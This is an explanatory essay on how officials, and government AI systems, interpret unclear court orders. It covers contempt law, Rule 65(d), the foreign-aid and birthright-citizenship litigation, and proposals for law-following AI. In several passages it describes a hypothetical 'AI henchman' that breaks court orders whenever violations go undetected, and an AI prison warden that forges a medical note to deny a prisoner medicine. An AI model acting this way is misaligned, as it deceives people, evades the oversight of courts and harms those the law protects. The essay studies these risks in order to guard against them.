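# Interpreting Unclear Court Orders in Good Faith, and What Government AI Should Do with Them

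## Court orders, contempt and the limits of a rule to obey

A court order is a judge's binding instruction to someone involved in a lawsuit. When people sue the United States government over a policy, the order that matters most is usually an injunction, which forbids or requires specified acts and can be enforced with penalties. Officials must obey an injunction, even a mistaken one, until a court suspends or reverses it. That duty can be hard to carry out because orders often leave open what they forbid, whom they protect or when something has to happen. Officials and their lawyers have always had to deal with such gaps, and engineers may now have to as well, since some legal scholars want AI systems that do government work to follow the law whatever their operators tell them.

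Take an invented example. A federal health agency uses an automated system to pay grants to 400 rural clinics. The head of the agency freezes the payments, thirty of the clinics sue, and late on a Friday a judge issues this order against the agency and its head:

> Defendants shall not suspend payments to grantees of the Rural Clinic Program and shall restore payments already suspended.

The freeze is plainly a suspension. But the system also holds back individual payments when an invoice looks like a duplicate, and it is unclear whether the judge meant to stop that too. This overlap is realistic, since *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists fraud detection in government payments among the jobs AI agents could take on. "Grantees" could mean the thirty clinics that sued or all 400. The order also gives no date, so the system could restore the money that night or in the next monthly run,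 and a small clinic might miss its payroll in between.

The words "suspend" and "grantees" make the order ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more reasonable readings. The missing date also makes it underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the reader must decide in order to comply.

Something similar happened in February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025). On February 13, a federal judge in Washington barred the State Department from suspending certain foreign-aid funds. The judge granted motions to enforce that order on February 20 and February 25, the second time giving the government until 11:59 p.m. the next day to pay certain sums. Chief Justice John Roberts paused the February 25 ruling shortly before the deadline. On March 5, twenty days after the original order, the Supreme Court declined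 to block the ruling, with four justices dissenting. Since the deadline had passed, the majority told the judge to "clarify what obligations the Government must fulfill" and to consider what timetable was feasible.

### Orders, contempt and who does what

The foreign-aid order was a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency injunction that a judge often issues within hours and before full argument. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case continues, and a permanent injunction follows a final decision. A judge in a hurry may issue a minute order, a brief written order that the court enters directly on its docket (the running record of the case).

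A stay suspends all or part of a court order, usually during an appeal. Courts also use the word for a pause on an agency's own action, such as a new regulation. The Congressional Research Service explains that this second kind of stay acts on the regulation and does not order anyone to do anything, so a court cannot punish anyone for contempt of it. If the government tries to enforce the regulation anyway, the court may add an injunction. An AI system instructed to "obey court orders" would have to identify which of these it was reading before it could interpret the word "suspend".

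Contempt of court is disobedience that a court can penalize. Civil contempt is meant to compel compliance or compensate the other side, so a fine or jail term can end when the person complies. Criminal contempt punishes someone for wilfully violating a clear order. The president can pardon criminal contempt but cannot lift civil sanctions.

The court that made the order, called the issuing court, can explain, change or enforce it. An appeals court can stay or reverse it. The agency is typically the defendant and must comply with the order, while the Justice Department normally argues the agency's case. The department also has two roles that can conflict with representing the agency. A judge who wants to prosecute criminal contempt must generally first ask the department's lawyers to do it, and appoints an outside lawyer only if they decline. The US Marshals, who arrest people for contempt,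 are also part of the department.

Nicholas Parrillo's 2018 survey of contempt proceedings against the federal government, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, found that judges sometimes hold agencies or officials in contempt but rarely fine or jail anyone, and that appeals courts often halt the sanctions that judges do impose. The survey also reports that presidents have nonetheless complied with federal court orders. If fear of punishment explains only part of that compliance, much of the rest must come from the habits and convictions of the people who carry out the government's work. An agency that replaces those people with software cannot count on those habits and convictions.

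### The proposal to build AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building legal compliance into AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. They assume that such an agent is loyal, meaning it follows its principal's instructions and acts for its principal's benefit, and ask how it behaves when the principal would gain from breaking the law. A law-following AI refuses to break the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks it whenever doing so serves the principal and holds back only when the principal might get into trouble.

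O'Keefe and colleagues note that a court could order a principal to keep its AI henchman within the law, but the henchman would treat the order as one more risk to manage. It would break the order if it could benefit its principal that way without exposing the principal to contempt. Court orders therefore bind such an agent only to the extent that somebody can detect the violation and attribute it to a human being.

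The paper's greatest concern is AI agents that hold state power, partly because the existing checks work on people. An official who violates someone's rights risks prosecution and sometimes a suit for damages, though immunity rules limit these suits. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. In the paper's example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden but may have nobody to sue if the warden is an AI agent, because the agent is not a "person" under the civil rights statute and the medical staff acted on its deception. The example depends on a state with unusually strong immunity from suit, so the gap it shows is possible but not typical. The prisoner was trying to reach a lawyer to get a temporary restraining order when time ran out, and the order would have saved the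 prisoner's sight only if the AI warden obeyed it.

Their other reason is political. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A workforce of henchmen would remove that obstacle.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that public servants should refuse illegal orders in the first place. On their view, penalties after the fact are a poor substitute because immunity doctrines protect the government even when it acts lawlessly. They suggest that Congress require agencies, as a condition of funding for AI agents, to prove by a specified test that an agent follows the law before deploying it. They are most concerned about coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration.

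Scholars used to doubt that this was technically possible. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote, wrote that someone would have to translate a judge's injunction into code that a robot could understand. Modern systems can work from the injunction's English, so that worry has faded. But the English may not settle what the order requires. If the judge left out a date, for example, a system can't recover it by reading the order better.

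The proposal has not become standard practice. Developers tell their models to comply with applicable laws, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current systems are not generally designed to comply with the law. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal does not require perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. Their list of unsolved problems includes how an agent should decide what an unclear law requires and how anyone could tell a good-faith reading from a rationalization.

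In a later research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask, but do not answer, whether engineers can design executive-branch AI to comply automatically with court orders. They ask because they think AI is likely to strengthen the president against the courts and Congress. Human subordinates sometimes resist orders or leak to the press, and AI systems by default would do neither. AI systems could also act so fast, and on such a scale, that the harm is complete before a judge can step in.

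The word "automatically" in their question is ambiguous. It could mean that the system complies without waiting for an agency official's permission, which engineers can at least aim for. It could also mean that the system complies without anyone having to interpret the order, which is impossible for an order like the one about the clinics.

### Why a hard constraint leaves judgment in place

A hard constraint is a rule that an AI system must follow regardless of its other instructions or goals. Suppose the clinics' payment system has the hard constraint "obey court orders" and the engineering is perfect, so the constraint never fails.

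1. The constraint settles priority. If the head of the agency tells the system to keep the freeze and the judge's order forbids it, the order wins.
2. To act, the system needs something more definite than the order, such as "pay all 400 clinics tonight" or "pay the thirty that sued at the end of the month". The order contains neither instruction, and the word "obey" does not choose between them.
3. The choice has to come from somewhere else. Engineers may have trained the system to read orders broadly. Agency staff may have put a definition of "grantee" into its standing instructions, or an agency lawyer may send a memo. The judge may answer a question.
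4. The constraint then attaches to whichever reading the system received. If the memo limits "grantees" to the thirty clinics that sued, the system will leave the other 370 unpaid and record full compliance. A perfect constraint makes this worse in one respect, because a doubtful clerk might have paid them anyway or raised an objection.
5. Whoever supplied the reading has decided whether 370 clinics get their money. If it was the agency's lawyer, then the agency has kept part of the power that the constraint was there to take away.

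It is only part of the power, because the order's wording still rules out some readings. Nobody can honestly read the order as permission to keep freezing the thirty clinics.

Someone has to give the system the order's wording and also tell it whether the order is in force. In the foreign-aid case, the deadline on February 26, 2025 was in force for most of the day, until the Chief Justice stayed it shortly before midnight. A system that relied on the agency to report the stay would have depended on the agency for whether it had a duty, as well as for what that duty was.

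Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, call the general pattern the "law of conservation of judgment". When designers remove judgment from one stage of a decision, it moves to another. They put two Supreme Court questions, on abortion and affirmative action, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with four different instructions about how to interpret the Constitution. The two models agreed every time. On abortion, a short instruction to follow the Constitution's original public meaning reversed the answer the models gave when no method was specified. A longer description of the same method, which stressed how often the original meaning fails to settle a question, restored the first answer. The models changed their answers in all eight cases when the researchers gave them standard counterarguments.

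Those models are long out of date, and Coan and Surden present the exercise as an illustration. Newer models may well be less easily swayed by counterarguments. Progress is less likely to remove the effect of the instructions, since a better model should follow them at least as closely, and a person still has to write them. The comparison with court orders is loose in one important way, though. Unlike the Constitution's framers, who are dead, the judge who wrote an order is usually available a few days later to clarify it.

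Law has its own tools for narrowing the choice. Kolt and colleagues observe that any rule in natural language leaves some ambiguity, whether a legislature or an AI company wrote it, and that precedent and the established rules of interpretation partly resolve it. These tools would help the payment system, perhaps a good deal, but someone still has to decide which ones it uses and what happens when they conflict.

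None of this shows that courts should supply the missing content. Under present practice, the president can issue readings of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring AI agents to reject some of those readings would intrude on that authority. They also warn that if every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, even when the ruling was mistaken. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear disputes over the law that governs such agents. Deciding whether a system should take its questions to the issuing court or to the government's lawyers therefore means deciding who has the power to settle what is left unclear, and a hard constraint cannot make that choice.

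A good reply to all this is that a constraint with unclear limits still settles the clear cases. Every reasonable reading of the order protects the thirty clinics that sued over the freeze, so if the agency head tells the system to freeze their payments again the next morning, it will refuse. The henchman argument is mainly about open defiance of this kind. Coan and Surden accept that some legal questions have clear and widely agreed answers, and think that AI might help sort the easy cases from the hard ones.

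The reply succeeds against open defiance but does much less against delay, because the order sets no date, even for the thirty clinics, whose right to the money is clear. An agency that wants to hold out can concede everything except the timing. Officials can also shift their conduct to where the order is unclear. For example, the agency could lift the freeze but tighten the duplicate-invoice check until nearly every payment is waiting for review. The clinics would be no better off, but the agency could now argue that nothing is "suspended". In an automated system, officials could do this by changing one setting. Deciding that an order is unclear also involves interpreting it, and an agency that dislikes an order has a strong incentive to find it unclear.

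How well a hard constraint works therefore depends heavily on how the judge drafts the order. Federal procedure requires an injunction to describe the acts it restrains in reasonable detail, and the more detail the judge includes, the less the agency can fill in for itself.

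## What an order must say and whom it binds

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) governs the wording and reach of injunctions and temporary restraining orders in the federal courts. Its first half requires the judge to do three things:

1. give the reasons for the order,
2. state its terms specifically, and
3. describe the acts it forbids or requires in reasonable detail, without sending the reader to the complaint or some other document.

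The second half of the rule lists the people an order binds. The rule does not cover whom an order protects. Judges decide that under separate law, which the Supreme Court changed sharply in 2025.

### Reasons, terms and acts

The Friday-night order about the clinics would mostly fail the first half of the rule. The judge gave no reasons, and "suspend" names an act without enough detail for the agency to know whether it may still hold back a duplicate invoice. The order at least doesn't require anyone to open another document to read it.

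In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court explained why these requirements matter. A lower court had found Wisconsin's system for committing people to mental hospitals unconstitutional, but its judgment only referred the reader to its opinion, so the justices sent the case back. In *CPC International, Incorporated v. Skippy Incorporated*, the appeals judge Wilkinson (2000) drew two purposes from that decision. The first is fair notice, so that no court punishes people under a decree too vague to understand. The second is review, because an appeals court can't easily judge an order if it can't tell what the lower court ordered.

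In the *Skippy* case, an appeals court threw out an order largely because the judge had not given reasons for it. In 1986 a court had barred the owner of a cartoon character called Skippy from claiming the right to use the name on food, because a peanut butter maker held that right. The owner later put up a website accusing the peanut butter maker of stealing the name. A judge ordered the owner to delete about ten pages of text and attached a copy with the passages highlighted, so it was clear what to delete. But the judge did not explain how the passages violated the 1986 order, and some of them only asked readers for help with the lawsuit. The appeals court also relied on free-speech grounds.

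Reasons help a reader understand an order, but they don't add to what it forbids. In *Linwood T. Ford et al. v. Edward Kammerer et al* (1971), a judge had issued an injunction about how a labor union disciplined its members. The judge's written findings clearly showed that the judge considered summary punishment illegal, but the injunction didn't mention it. When the judge later held union officials in contempt over such punishment, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed. An AI system that reads a judge's opinion together with the order therefore has to keep track of which sentences are commands.

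The ban on referring to other documents is harder to apply than it looks. Judge Laplante (2025), in *Order Granting Petitioners' Motion for Classwide Preliminary Injunction*, barred several federal agencies from enforcing the executive order "Protecting the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship", President Trump's first attempt to limit birthright citizenship, the rule that almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen. A reader has to open the executive order to learn what conduct the judge stopped. Judges routinely block policies this way, and everyone knows which policy they mean. The weakness of this approach became important when the president signed a second order under a slightly different title.

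### The Philadelphia dock case

The leading decision on vague orders is the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Longshoremen's Association, Local 1291 v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). Dockworkers in Philadelphia sometimes reported for an 8 a.m. start and learned that work would not start until 1 p.m. Their union read its contract as guaranteeing them four hours' pay for the lost morning, at least in some cases of bad weather. The employers' association thought they were owed one hour's pay. In June 1965 an arbitrator sided with the employers.

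In July and again in September, crews stopped work over new delays. The union's lawyer, Abraham Freedman, argued that the arbitrator's ruling did not control these disputes. The ruling covered delays announced at 7:30 a.m., and the union maintained that nobody had given the men that notice this time. The trial judge, Ralph Body, expressed no opinion on the argument and ordered the union to "comply with and to abide by" the arbitrator's award. The order contained no other command.

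Freedman asked what the order meant, and Body replied that Freedman would have to determine that. Freedman said he had to advise his client and didn't know what to say. Body answered, "You read the English language and I do." Freedman then asked whether the order prohibited strikes. The question was fair, because the employers had told the court they were not asking it to stop work stoppages. Body replied that Freedman knew what the arbitration was about, and closed the hearing.

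More disputes disrupted the port in February 1966, and the employers accused the union of contempt. At the hearing on March 1, Freedman could not find out what the union was accused of doing. At some points the offence seemed to be the work stoppage, and at others the union's request for a meeting to discuss the grievance. The employers' lawyer also suggested that union officials had violated the order by criticizing the award and by not telling the men that their stoppage was unauthorized. Body declared the strike "illegal" under the circumstances, held the union in civil contempt and fined it $100,000 a day, starting at 2 p.m. that day. The appeals court upheld both the order and the contempt finding, and considered the drafting problem "minor".

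The Supreme Court reversed both. The arbitrator's award was an abstract conclusion about the meaning of a contract, so an order to "comply" with it did not tell the union to do or stop doing anything. The justices called the error "both serious and decisive", and held that courts cannot penalize someone for disobeying a command that "defies comprehension". They distinguished the case from one in which a party fully understands an order and ignores it. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, would have sent the original order back for more precise findings. He thought the union might have acted in good faith, since the new dispute may have differed from the old one, but said the Court did not know.

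This case gives only limited support to an agency that wants leeway in interpreting an order. The Court found the order in that case unintelligible, whereas the clinic order is intelligible on either reading and its core is plain. Freedman had also repeatedly asked the judge in open court what the order meant. An agency that raised its doubts only after being accused of contempt would be in a much weaker position.

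### When a court can punish

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for civil contempt in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). A bankruptcy court had released an Oregon man from his debts, and former business partners then tried to collect legal fees from him. The Court ruled unanimously that a judge may hold a creditor in civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred what the creditor did. The case was about bankruptcy, but the justices took the test from the general law of injunctions.

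The test is objective. The Court rejected a rule that would have excused a creditor for any good-faith belief, however unreasonable. It also rejected a rule close to strict liability, which would have held a creditor liable for knowing of the order and intending the act. A judge may still consider good faith when choosing the sanction. If a party has persistently violated orders, the judge can make that party bear the risk of any uncertainty.

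For criminal contempt, a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific, that the accused violated it, and that the violation was wilful. Clarity was one of the disputes in the contempt case over the March 2025 deportation flights. In both civil and criminal contempt, courts resolve doubts about an order's wording in favour of the accused. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit called this a long-standing rule and applied it to omissions as well as ambiguities.

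If the agency keeps the freeze on the thirty clinics that sued, it has no fair ground of doubt, and a judge can hold it in contempt. If it pays those thirty and leaves out the other 370, it probably has one, because "grantees" can reasonably mean either group. It probably also has one if it holds back a single invoice that looks like a duplicate. Tightening the duplicate check until nearly every payment is waiting for review is a closer call. A judge could well find that no reasonable reader would think the order allowed it, and the agency's initial defiance would make that finding easier.

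### An order can bind further than a court can punish

These thresholds determine when a court may impose a penalty. An order can require more than a court could punish an agency for failing to do, so anyone trying to obey the order should not use the thresholds to decide what it requires.

Suppose the agency's staff read the clinic order carefully and conclude that the judge probably meant all 400 clinics, though they aren't certain and a reasonable person could disagree. Under the fair-ground-of-doubt test, no court could hold them in contempt for paying only the thirty. But the test is not a reason to choose a reading they think is probably wrong. If they want to do what the judge required, they should pay the rest, or at least ask the judge promptly.

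Court practice gives this distinction some support. A judge can enforce an order without punishing anyone, as the judge in the foreign-aid dispute did twice. Such enforcement makes sense only if the original order already required something, even though its terms left room for argument. The *Taggart* test also rests on how severe a remedy contempt is. That severity is a reason to be careful about penalties, but it has little bearing on what an order means.

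Some decisions support the other side, however. In *Ford*, the appeals court wrote that a party must obey an injunction, right or wrong, but "only to the extent it reasonably specifies the conduct prohibited". On that view, a party has no duty to obey the parts of an injunction that are not reasonably specific. In the dock case, the Supreme Court canceled the fine and also struck down the order, rather than leaving the union to obey it as best it could.

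Both cases fit the distinction if one separates orders that don't address some conduct from orders that address it unclearly. The injunction in *Ford* contained no language aimed at summary punishment, and Body's order contained no operative command. The clinic order does address payments to "grantees", and the only doubt is how many clinics that word covers. But the *Ford* opinion did not draw this line, and a government lawyer could cite it in good faith for the narrower duty. The wider duty is therefore better understood as part of honest compliance than as a settled rule of law.

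An AI system built to avoid contempt would always take the narrowest defensible reading of an order, because doubts about wording favour the accused. It would behave like a cautious version of O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman. A system built to obey would have to work out which reading is most likely to be right. Engineers could describe both systems as having the hard constraint "obey court orders", and the two would act identically until an order was unclear.

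### Whom the order binds

Under the second half of Rule 65(d), an order binds three groups: the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds them only if they have actual notice of the order, though nobody has to hand them a copy. The version of the rule in the dock case was ambiguous about whether parties needed notice too, and a 2007 revision made clear that they do.

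Judges often copy this list into their orders. For example, an *Order* (2026) from the federal court in Washington barred the attorney general and the secretaries of state and the treasury from enforcing an official designation of Francesca Albanese. It also covered their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and everyone in active concert with them.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of the list in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945). The National Labor Relations Board had ordered a company and its "successors and assigns" to stop certain labor practices. The company objected that this wording could bind people who had never been in the case. The Court let the wording stand but read it narrowly. Defendants cannot evade an order by getting someone else to do what it forbids, so the order binds people who help them violate it, but not people who act independently and whose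 rights no court has decided. Whether it binds a particular successor depends on the facts of that successor's relationship with the defendant.

In government cases, whom an order binds depends largely on which agencies the plaintiffs named. Laplante's New Hampshire injunction listed the departments of Homeland Security, State and Agriculture and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. It did not list the Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers that newborns need. A clerk at that agency who read only this injunction would have had to ask whether the agency was in active concert with one that the judge had named. The injunction in a parallel Maryland case clearly covered the agency, which was a defendant there through its commissioner, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *CASA, Inc., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2026) records.

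Courts rarely bind the president personally. In another New Hampshire case about the first birthright order, an appeals court removed the president from the injunction in October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Hampshire Indonesian Community Support v. Trump*, the court found that enjoining the agency officials who would enforce the order could achieve the same aims. That reasoning assumes that agency officials carry out the president's policy. If the White House ever ran an AI system that carried out a policy without them, a court would have to revisit that assumption.

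### An agency's AI system, its operators and its vendor

Nothing on the list in Rule 65(d) describes software. "Agents" comes closest, and computer scientists use the same word for AI systems that act on their own, but the legal term means a person who acts on another's behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court therefore has no obvious way to bind the clinics' payment system itself, or to hold it in contempt. How an order reaches the system depends on which people around it the order binds.

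The order clearly binds the agency, which is a defendant, has notice, and is forbidden to suspend payments. When the agency's software suspends a payment, the agency has suspended it, just as if it had used a rubber stamp, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that no employee made the decision. Civil contempt doesn't require wilfulness, so a judge need not work out what the system "intended" or "believed". The judge asks instead whether the agency had a fair ground of doubt about the order.

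The operators, who configure the system and keep it running, are employees of a party, so the order binds them once they know about it. Automation starts to weaken the rule here, because fewer people have a personal reason to make sure the agency complies. If 200 clerks process the payments, each must learn of the order and then has a personal duty to obey it, but if three engineers run a system that does the same work, the order directly binds at most three people. The engineers may know about the order but not how the system has classified a particular invoice, or nobody may have told them about the order. The order still binds the agency in either case.

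Criminal contempt is harder still, because it requires a wilful violation and the system has no legally relevant will. If an official knows what the order requires and sets the system to keep the freeze, a prosecutor can charge the official. But if the system misreads "grantees" on its own and nobody notices for a month, the agency has arguably violated the order even though no person has done so wilfully. O'Keefe and colleagues used the example of the AI warden to show a similar gap in civil rights law. Officials could exploit the gap in contempt law by choosing not to check what the system does, although a prosecutor could try to prove that they deliberately avoided finding out.

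The vendor's position depends on what it does for the agency:

- If the vendor sold the agency a finished program and has no continuing role, it is acting independently and the order almost certainly does not bind it.
- If the vendor runs the payment system for the agency under contract and takes the agency's instructions, it looks like an agent in the legal sense. The order binds it once it has notice.
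- If the vendor only hosts the underlying AI model and the agency's staff do everything else, it is probably not an agent. It could still be in active concert with the agency if it knew about the order and helped the agency to violate it, for example by writing a filter that kept the freeze in place under another name.

In the birthright litigation, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Objection to Plaintiffs' Motion to Clarify the Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says no one disputes that the government may not enlist a third party to enforce the blocked 2025 executive order against the people the injunction protects. It cites an appeals decision that binds aiders and abettors. An AI company that knowingly did for an agency what the injunction forbids the agency to do would be such a third party.

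Rule 65(d) is less useful when the judge needs the vendor to do something. Suppose the agency wants to restore the payments, but only the vendor can change the setting, and the vendor is slow. The vendor isn't helping the agency disobey, because the agency is trying to obey. The judge might instead use the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help with an FBI investigation, though the company had done nothing wrong. The clinics' lawyers could also ask the judge to add the vendor to the case.

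A vendor with notice of an unclear order has little incentive to challenge the agency's reading. If the agency asks for a configuration that pays only the thirty clinics, the vendor can point to the same fair ground of doubt as the agency, and it could lose the contract by refusing. Unless the contract or the design of the system provides otherwise, the agency's reading will usually prevail.

### Whom the order protects

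The clinic order doesn't make clear who the "grantees" are, though "defendants" is clear. Until 2025, a judge who thought a federal policy illegal could often block it for everyone in the country, whoever had sued, through a universal or nationwide injunction. Under that practice, a reader would naturally have taken "grantees" to mean all 400 clinics.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), holding by six votes to three that universal injunctions likely exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. Judges had blocked the first birthright executive order nationwide, and the government asked the justices to narrow the injunctions but not to decide whether the executive order was constitutional. A judge may give "complete relief" to the plaintiffs, and an injunction should go no further than that requires. If a pregnant woman sues, an order protecting her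 child gives her complete relief, and extending it to other women's children would not make her relief more complete.

Complete relief sometimes helps other people as a side effect. The Court gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour over loud music. The judge can only order the neighbour to turn it down, which helps everyone else on the street too. States that sue are a harder case. A Massachusetts judge had found that only a nationwide order would protect the states, and the justices left the lower courts to reconsider that.

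The thirty clinics are more like the pregnant plaintiff than the neighbour, because the agency can pay them without paying the other 370. If software can easily check every payment against a list of plaintiffs, one practical argument for a broad order, that the agency can't treat people separately, no longer applies.

*CASA* therefore gives the agency a respectable argument that "grantees" means the thirty that sued, since a judge who knows the law probably meant to stay within it. But although *CASA* limits what judges may order, it doesn't authorize an agency to narrow an order whose words are clear. If the judge had written "all 400 grantees, whether or not they are parties", the agency would have to pay all of them until a court stayed or reversed the order, even if the order plainly went too far under *CASA*.

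Plaintiffs who want broader protection have other routes. Roll Call's *Federal judge again blocks end to birthright citizenship* (2025) listed three that experts saw as available after *CASA*: class actions, suits by states whose injuries only a nationwide order could remedy, and claims under federal administrative law. CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* (2026) reported that groups challenging the president's policies had used such mechanisms to block those policies broadly.

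In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must first certify the class by finding, among other things, that it is large, its members share a common legal question and the named plaintiffs can represent the rest. The court can then protect every member. The lawyers in the Maryland birthright case filed a class complaint within hours of the *CASA* decision. In New Hampshire, Laplante provisionally certified a class and issued the injunction on July 10, 2025, less than two weeks after *CASA*. According to the magazine Reason, Laplante reasoned that "a single injunction" would give complete relief to every member.

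A class also removes some of the doubt about whom an order covers, because the judge has to define the class. Laplante's class covered children born on or after February 20, 2025 whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or only temporarily, and whose fathers were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Laplante left out parents and expectant parents, whom the plaintiffs had wanted to include. If the thirty clinics had sued on behalf of a class of "all clinics receiving payments under the program on the date of the freeze", nobody would need to argue about whom "grantees" covers.

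### The second birthright citizenship order

On June 30, 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, the Supreme Court upheld Laplante's injunction and held that children born in the United States to parents present unlawfully or temporarily are citizens at birth. Five justices reached that result under the Constitution. A sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, agreed that the executive order was unlawful but relied on a statute.

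The president responded on August 6 with a second executive order. Its title matched the first one's, except that it began "Continuing to Protect" instead of "Protecting". The new order tells agencies not to recognize the citizenship of four groups of children when neither parent is a citizen:

- children with a parent who is an "alien enemy", which includes members of designated terrorist organizations,
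- children with a parent who works for a foreign government, or for certain international organizations,
- children whose parent paid for access to birthright citizenship or used fraud to obtain it, and
- children born in US territories or territorial waters where no federal statute grants citizenship.

Five days later, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the New Hampshire court to declare that its existing injunction already covered the new order. The *Motion to Clarify the Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued that the case had always been about the president's attempts to invent exceptions to birthright citizenship, and that a court should not have to issue a new injunction every time a defendant finds a new way around the old one. The ACLU proposed wording that would bar "any actions to deny or infringe on the citizenship of class members",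 except for children of diplomats on an official State Department list. If the court decided that the existing injunction did not cover the new order, the ACLU asked it to change the injunction or issue another.

The Justice Department answered that there was nothing to clarify, because the injunction barred enforcement of one executive order, identified by title, and the new order rested on a different legal theory and identified different groups. The department said that neither the old injunction nor *Barbara* had decided anything about children of alien enemies, foreign government employees or people who came to the country to give birth. It argued that *Barbara* covered children of parents who were unlawfully or temporarily present "without more", and that the new order required something more. The department accepted that the government could not reissue a "slightly altered" version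 of the 2025 order, but denied that the new order was one.

The government had the better argument about the wording of the old injunction. Laplante had not ordered agencies to treat every class member as a citizen. As the department pointed out, the class definition included some ambassadors' children, who everyone agrees are not citizens at birth, so the injunction can hardly have guaranteed citizenship to the whole class. The ACLU's proposed wording was also very different from the sentence it was supposed to clarify.

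The government's reading of *Barbara* was much weaker. For example, a child born in Chicago to a groundskeeper at a foreign consulate belongs to the class if both parents are in the country on temporary visas. An agency would have refused to recognize the child's citizenship because of the mother's visa under the 2025 order, and would refuse because of her job under the 2026 order. The Supreme Court had just held that children of temporarily present parents are citizens, with narrow exceptions for groups such as the families of ambassadors. A consulate's groundskeeper does not have an ambassador's immunity, and existing federal regulations already treated the children of such employees as citizens.

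The Maryland judge, Deborah Boardman, had certified an identical class in 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Boardman at first declined to block the new order because the plaintiffs' lawsuit did not yet address it, but let them add it to their complaint. On September 2, 2026, Boardman issued a new injunction, finding the order likely unconstitutional for the certified class "for the simple reason" that the Supreme Court had already held that these children are citizens. Boardman did not decide whether the new exceptions were unconstitutional for everyone.

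The government had also argued that the challenge came too early because agencies had not yet issued guidance on how they would apply the order. Law & Crime's *Judge with long history of ruling against Trump's efforts* (2026) reports that Boardman answered that the order already commanded agencies to deny citizenship documents to broad categories of children, whatever the guidance said. In the opinion, quoted by All Rise News (2026), Boardman called the result an "indivisible injunction" that would benefit the entire class. That wording matches what *CASA* had left open for class actions.

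Boardman's route matters for anyone designing a system to obey courts. Between August 6 and September 2, a system with the rule "obey court orders" could have correctly read the two existing injunctions as naming only the 2025 executive order, and refused to recognize the groundskeeper's child. A system with the broader rule "follow the law" would also have had to consider *Barbara*, and would probably have recognized the child. A Supreme Court decision binds the government as a statement of law, but violating it is not contempt unless an injunction covers the conduct. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would have to consider both Supreme Court decisions and injunctions.

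The episode also shows a tension within Rule 65(d). An injunction against a named policy is about as specific as an order can be, but an agency can sidestep it by adopting a new policy. An injunction against a result, such as denying citizenship to members of a class, is harder to evade but leaves more for the reader to decide. If a judge makes such an order too general, it becomes a command to obey the law, which gives little notice of what is prohibited.

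On November 25, a third judge, Christopher Cooper in Washington, blocked the 2026 order for another class. This class covers children who fall into the new order's additional categories and were born on or after August 6, 2026, according to the Dispute Index's *Birthright citizenship executive order blocked by Judge Cooper* (2026). Cooper also refused to stay the injunction during an appeal. ABC News' *Judge blocks latest Trump effort to restrict birthright citizenship* (2026) reports that he wrote that the president "cannot carve out new exceptions" for children born in the country and subject to its laws.

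The second class matters for children outside the first. If the groundskeeper had been a lawful permanent resident, her child would not have been in Boardman's class, but the 2026 order would apparently still have applied, because it has no exception for permanent residents. Cooper's injunction appears to cover that child. So a system that processes passport applications would need the child's date of birth, both parents' immigration status and perhaps the mother's employer to work out which injunction applied. It would also have to check whether each injunction was still in force. The Justice Department has asked Boardman to dissolve the Maryland injunction, according to Law360's *DOJ Urges Judge To Lift Block On Birthright Citizenship Order*. The department argues that new agency guidance limits the policy to children born after it takes effect, and that the families who originally sued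 therefore no longer have a stake in the case.

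## How to read an unclear term

Even when it is settled which order applies and whom it binds, a single word in the order can have several meanings. Hessick and Morley (2021), in *Interpreting Injunctions*, found that American courts read injunctions in an "astonishingly wide range of contradictory approaches", and that scholars had written almost nothing about which approach is right. An official or an AI system can still work methodically, using aids that courts accept:

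1. Quote the operative words, meaning the ones that command or forbid something, exactly as the judge wrote them.
2. List every reading that a competent reader could hold, including those the agency would dislike.
3. Test each reading against the ordinary meaning of the words, the relief the winning side asked for, the reasons the court gave, the record of the hearing, and the harm the judge was trying to prevent.
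4. Choose the reading that fits best, and write down why it won and what counted against it.

The second step is the easiest to skip. Someone who lists only one reading will usually find that it passes the tests.

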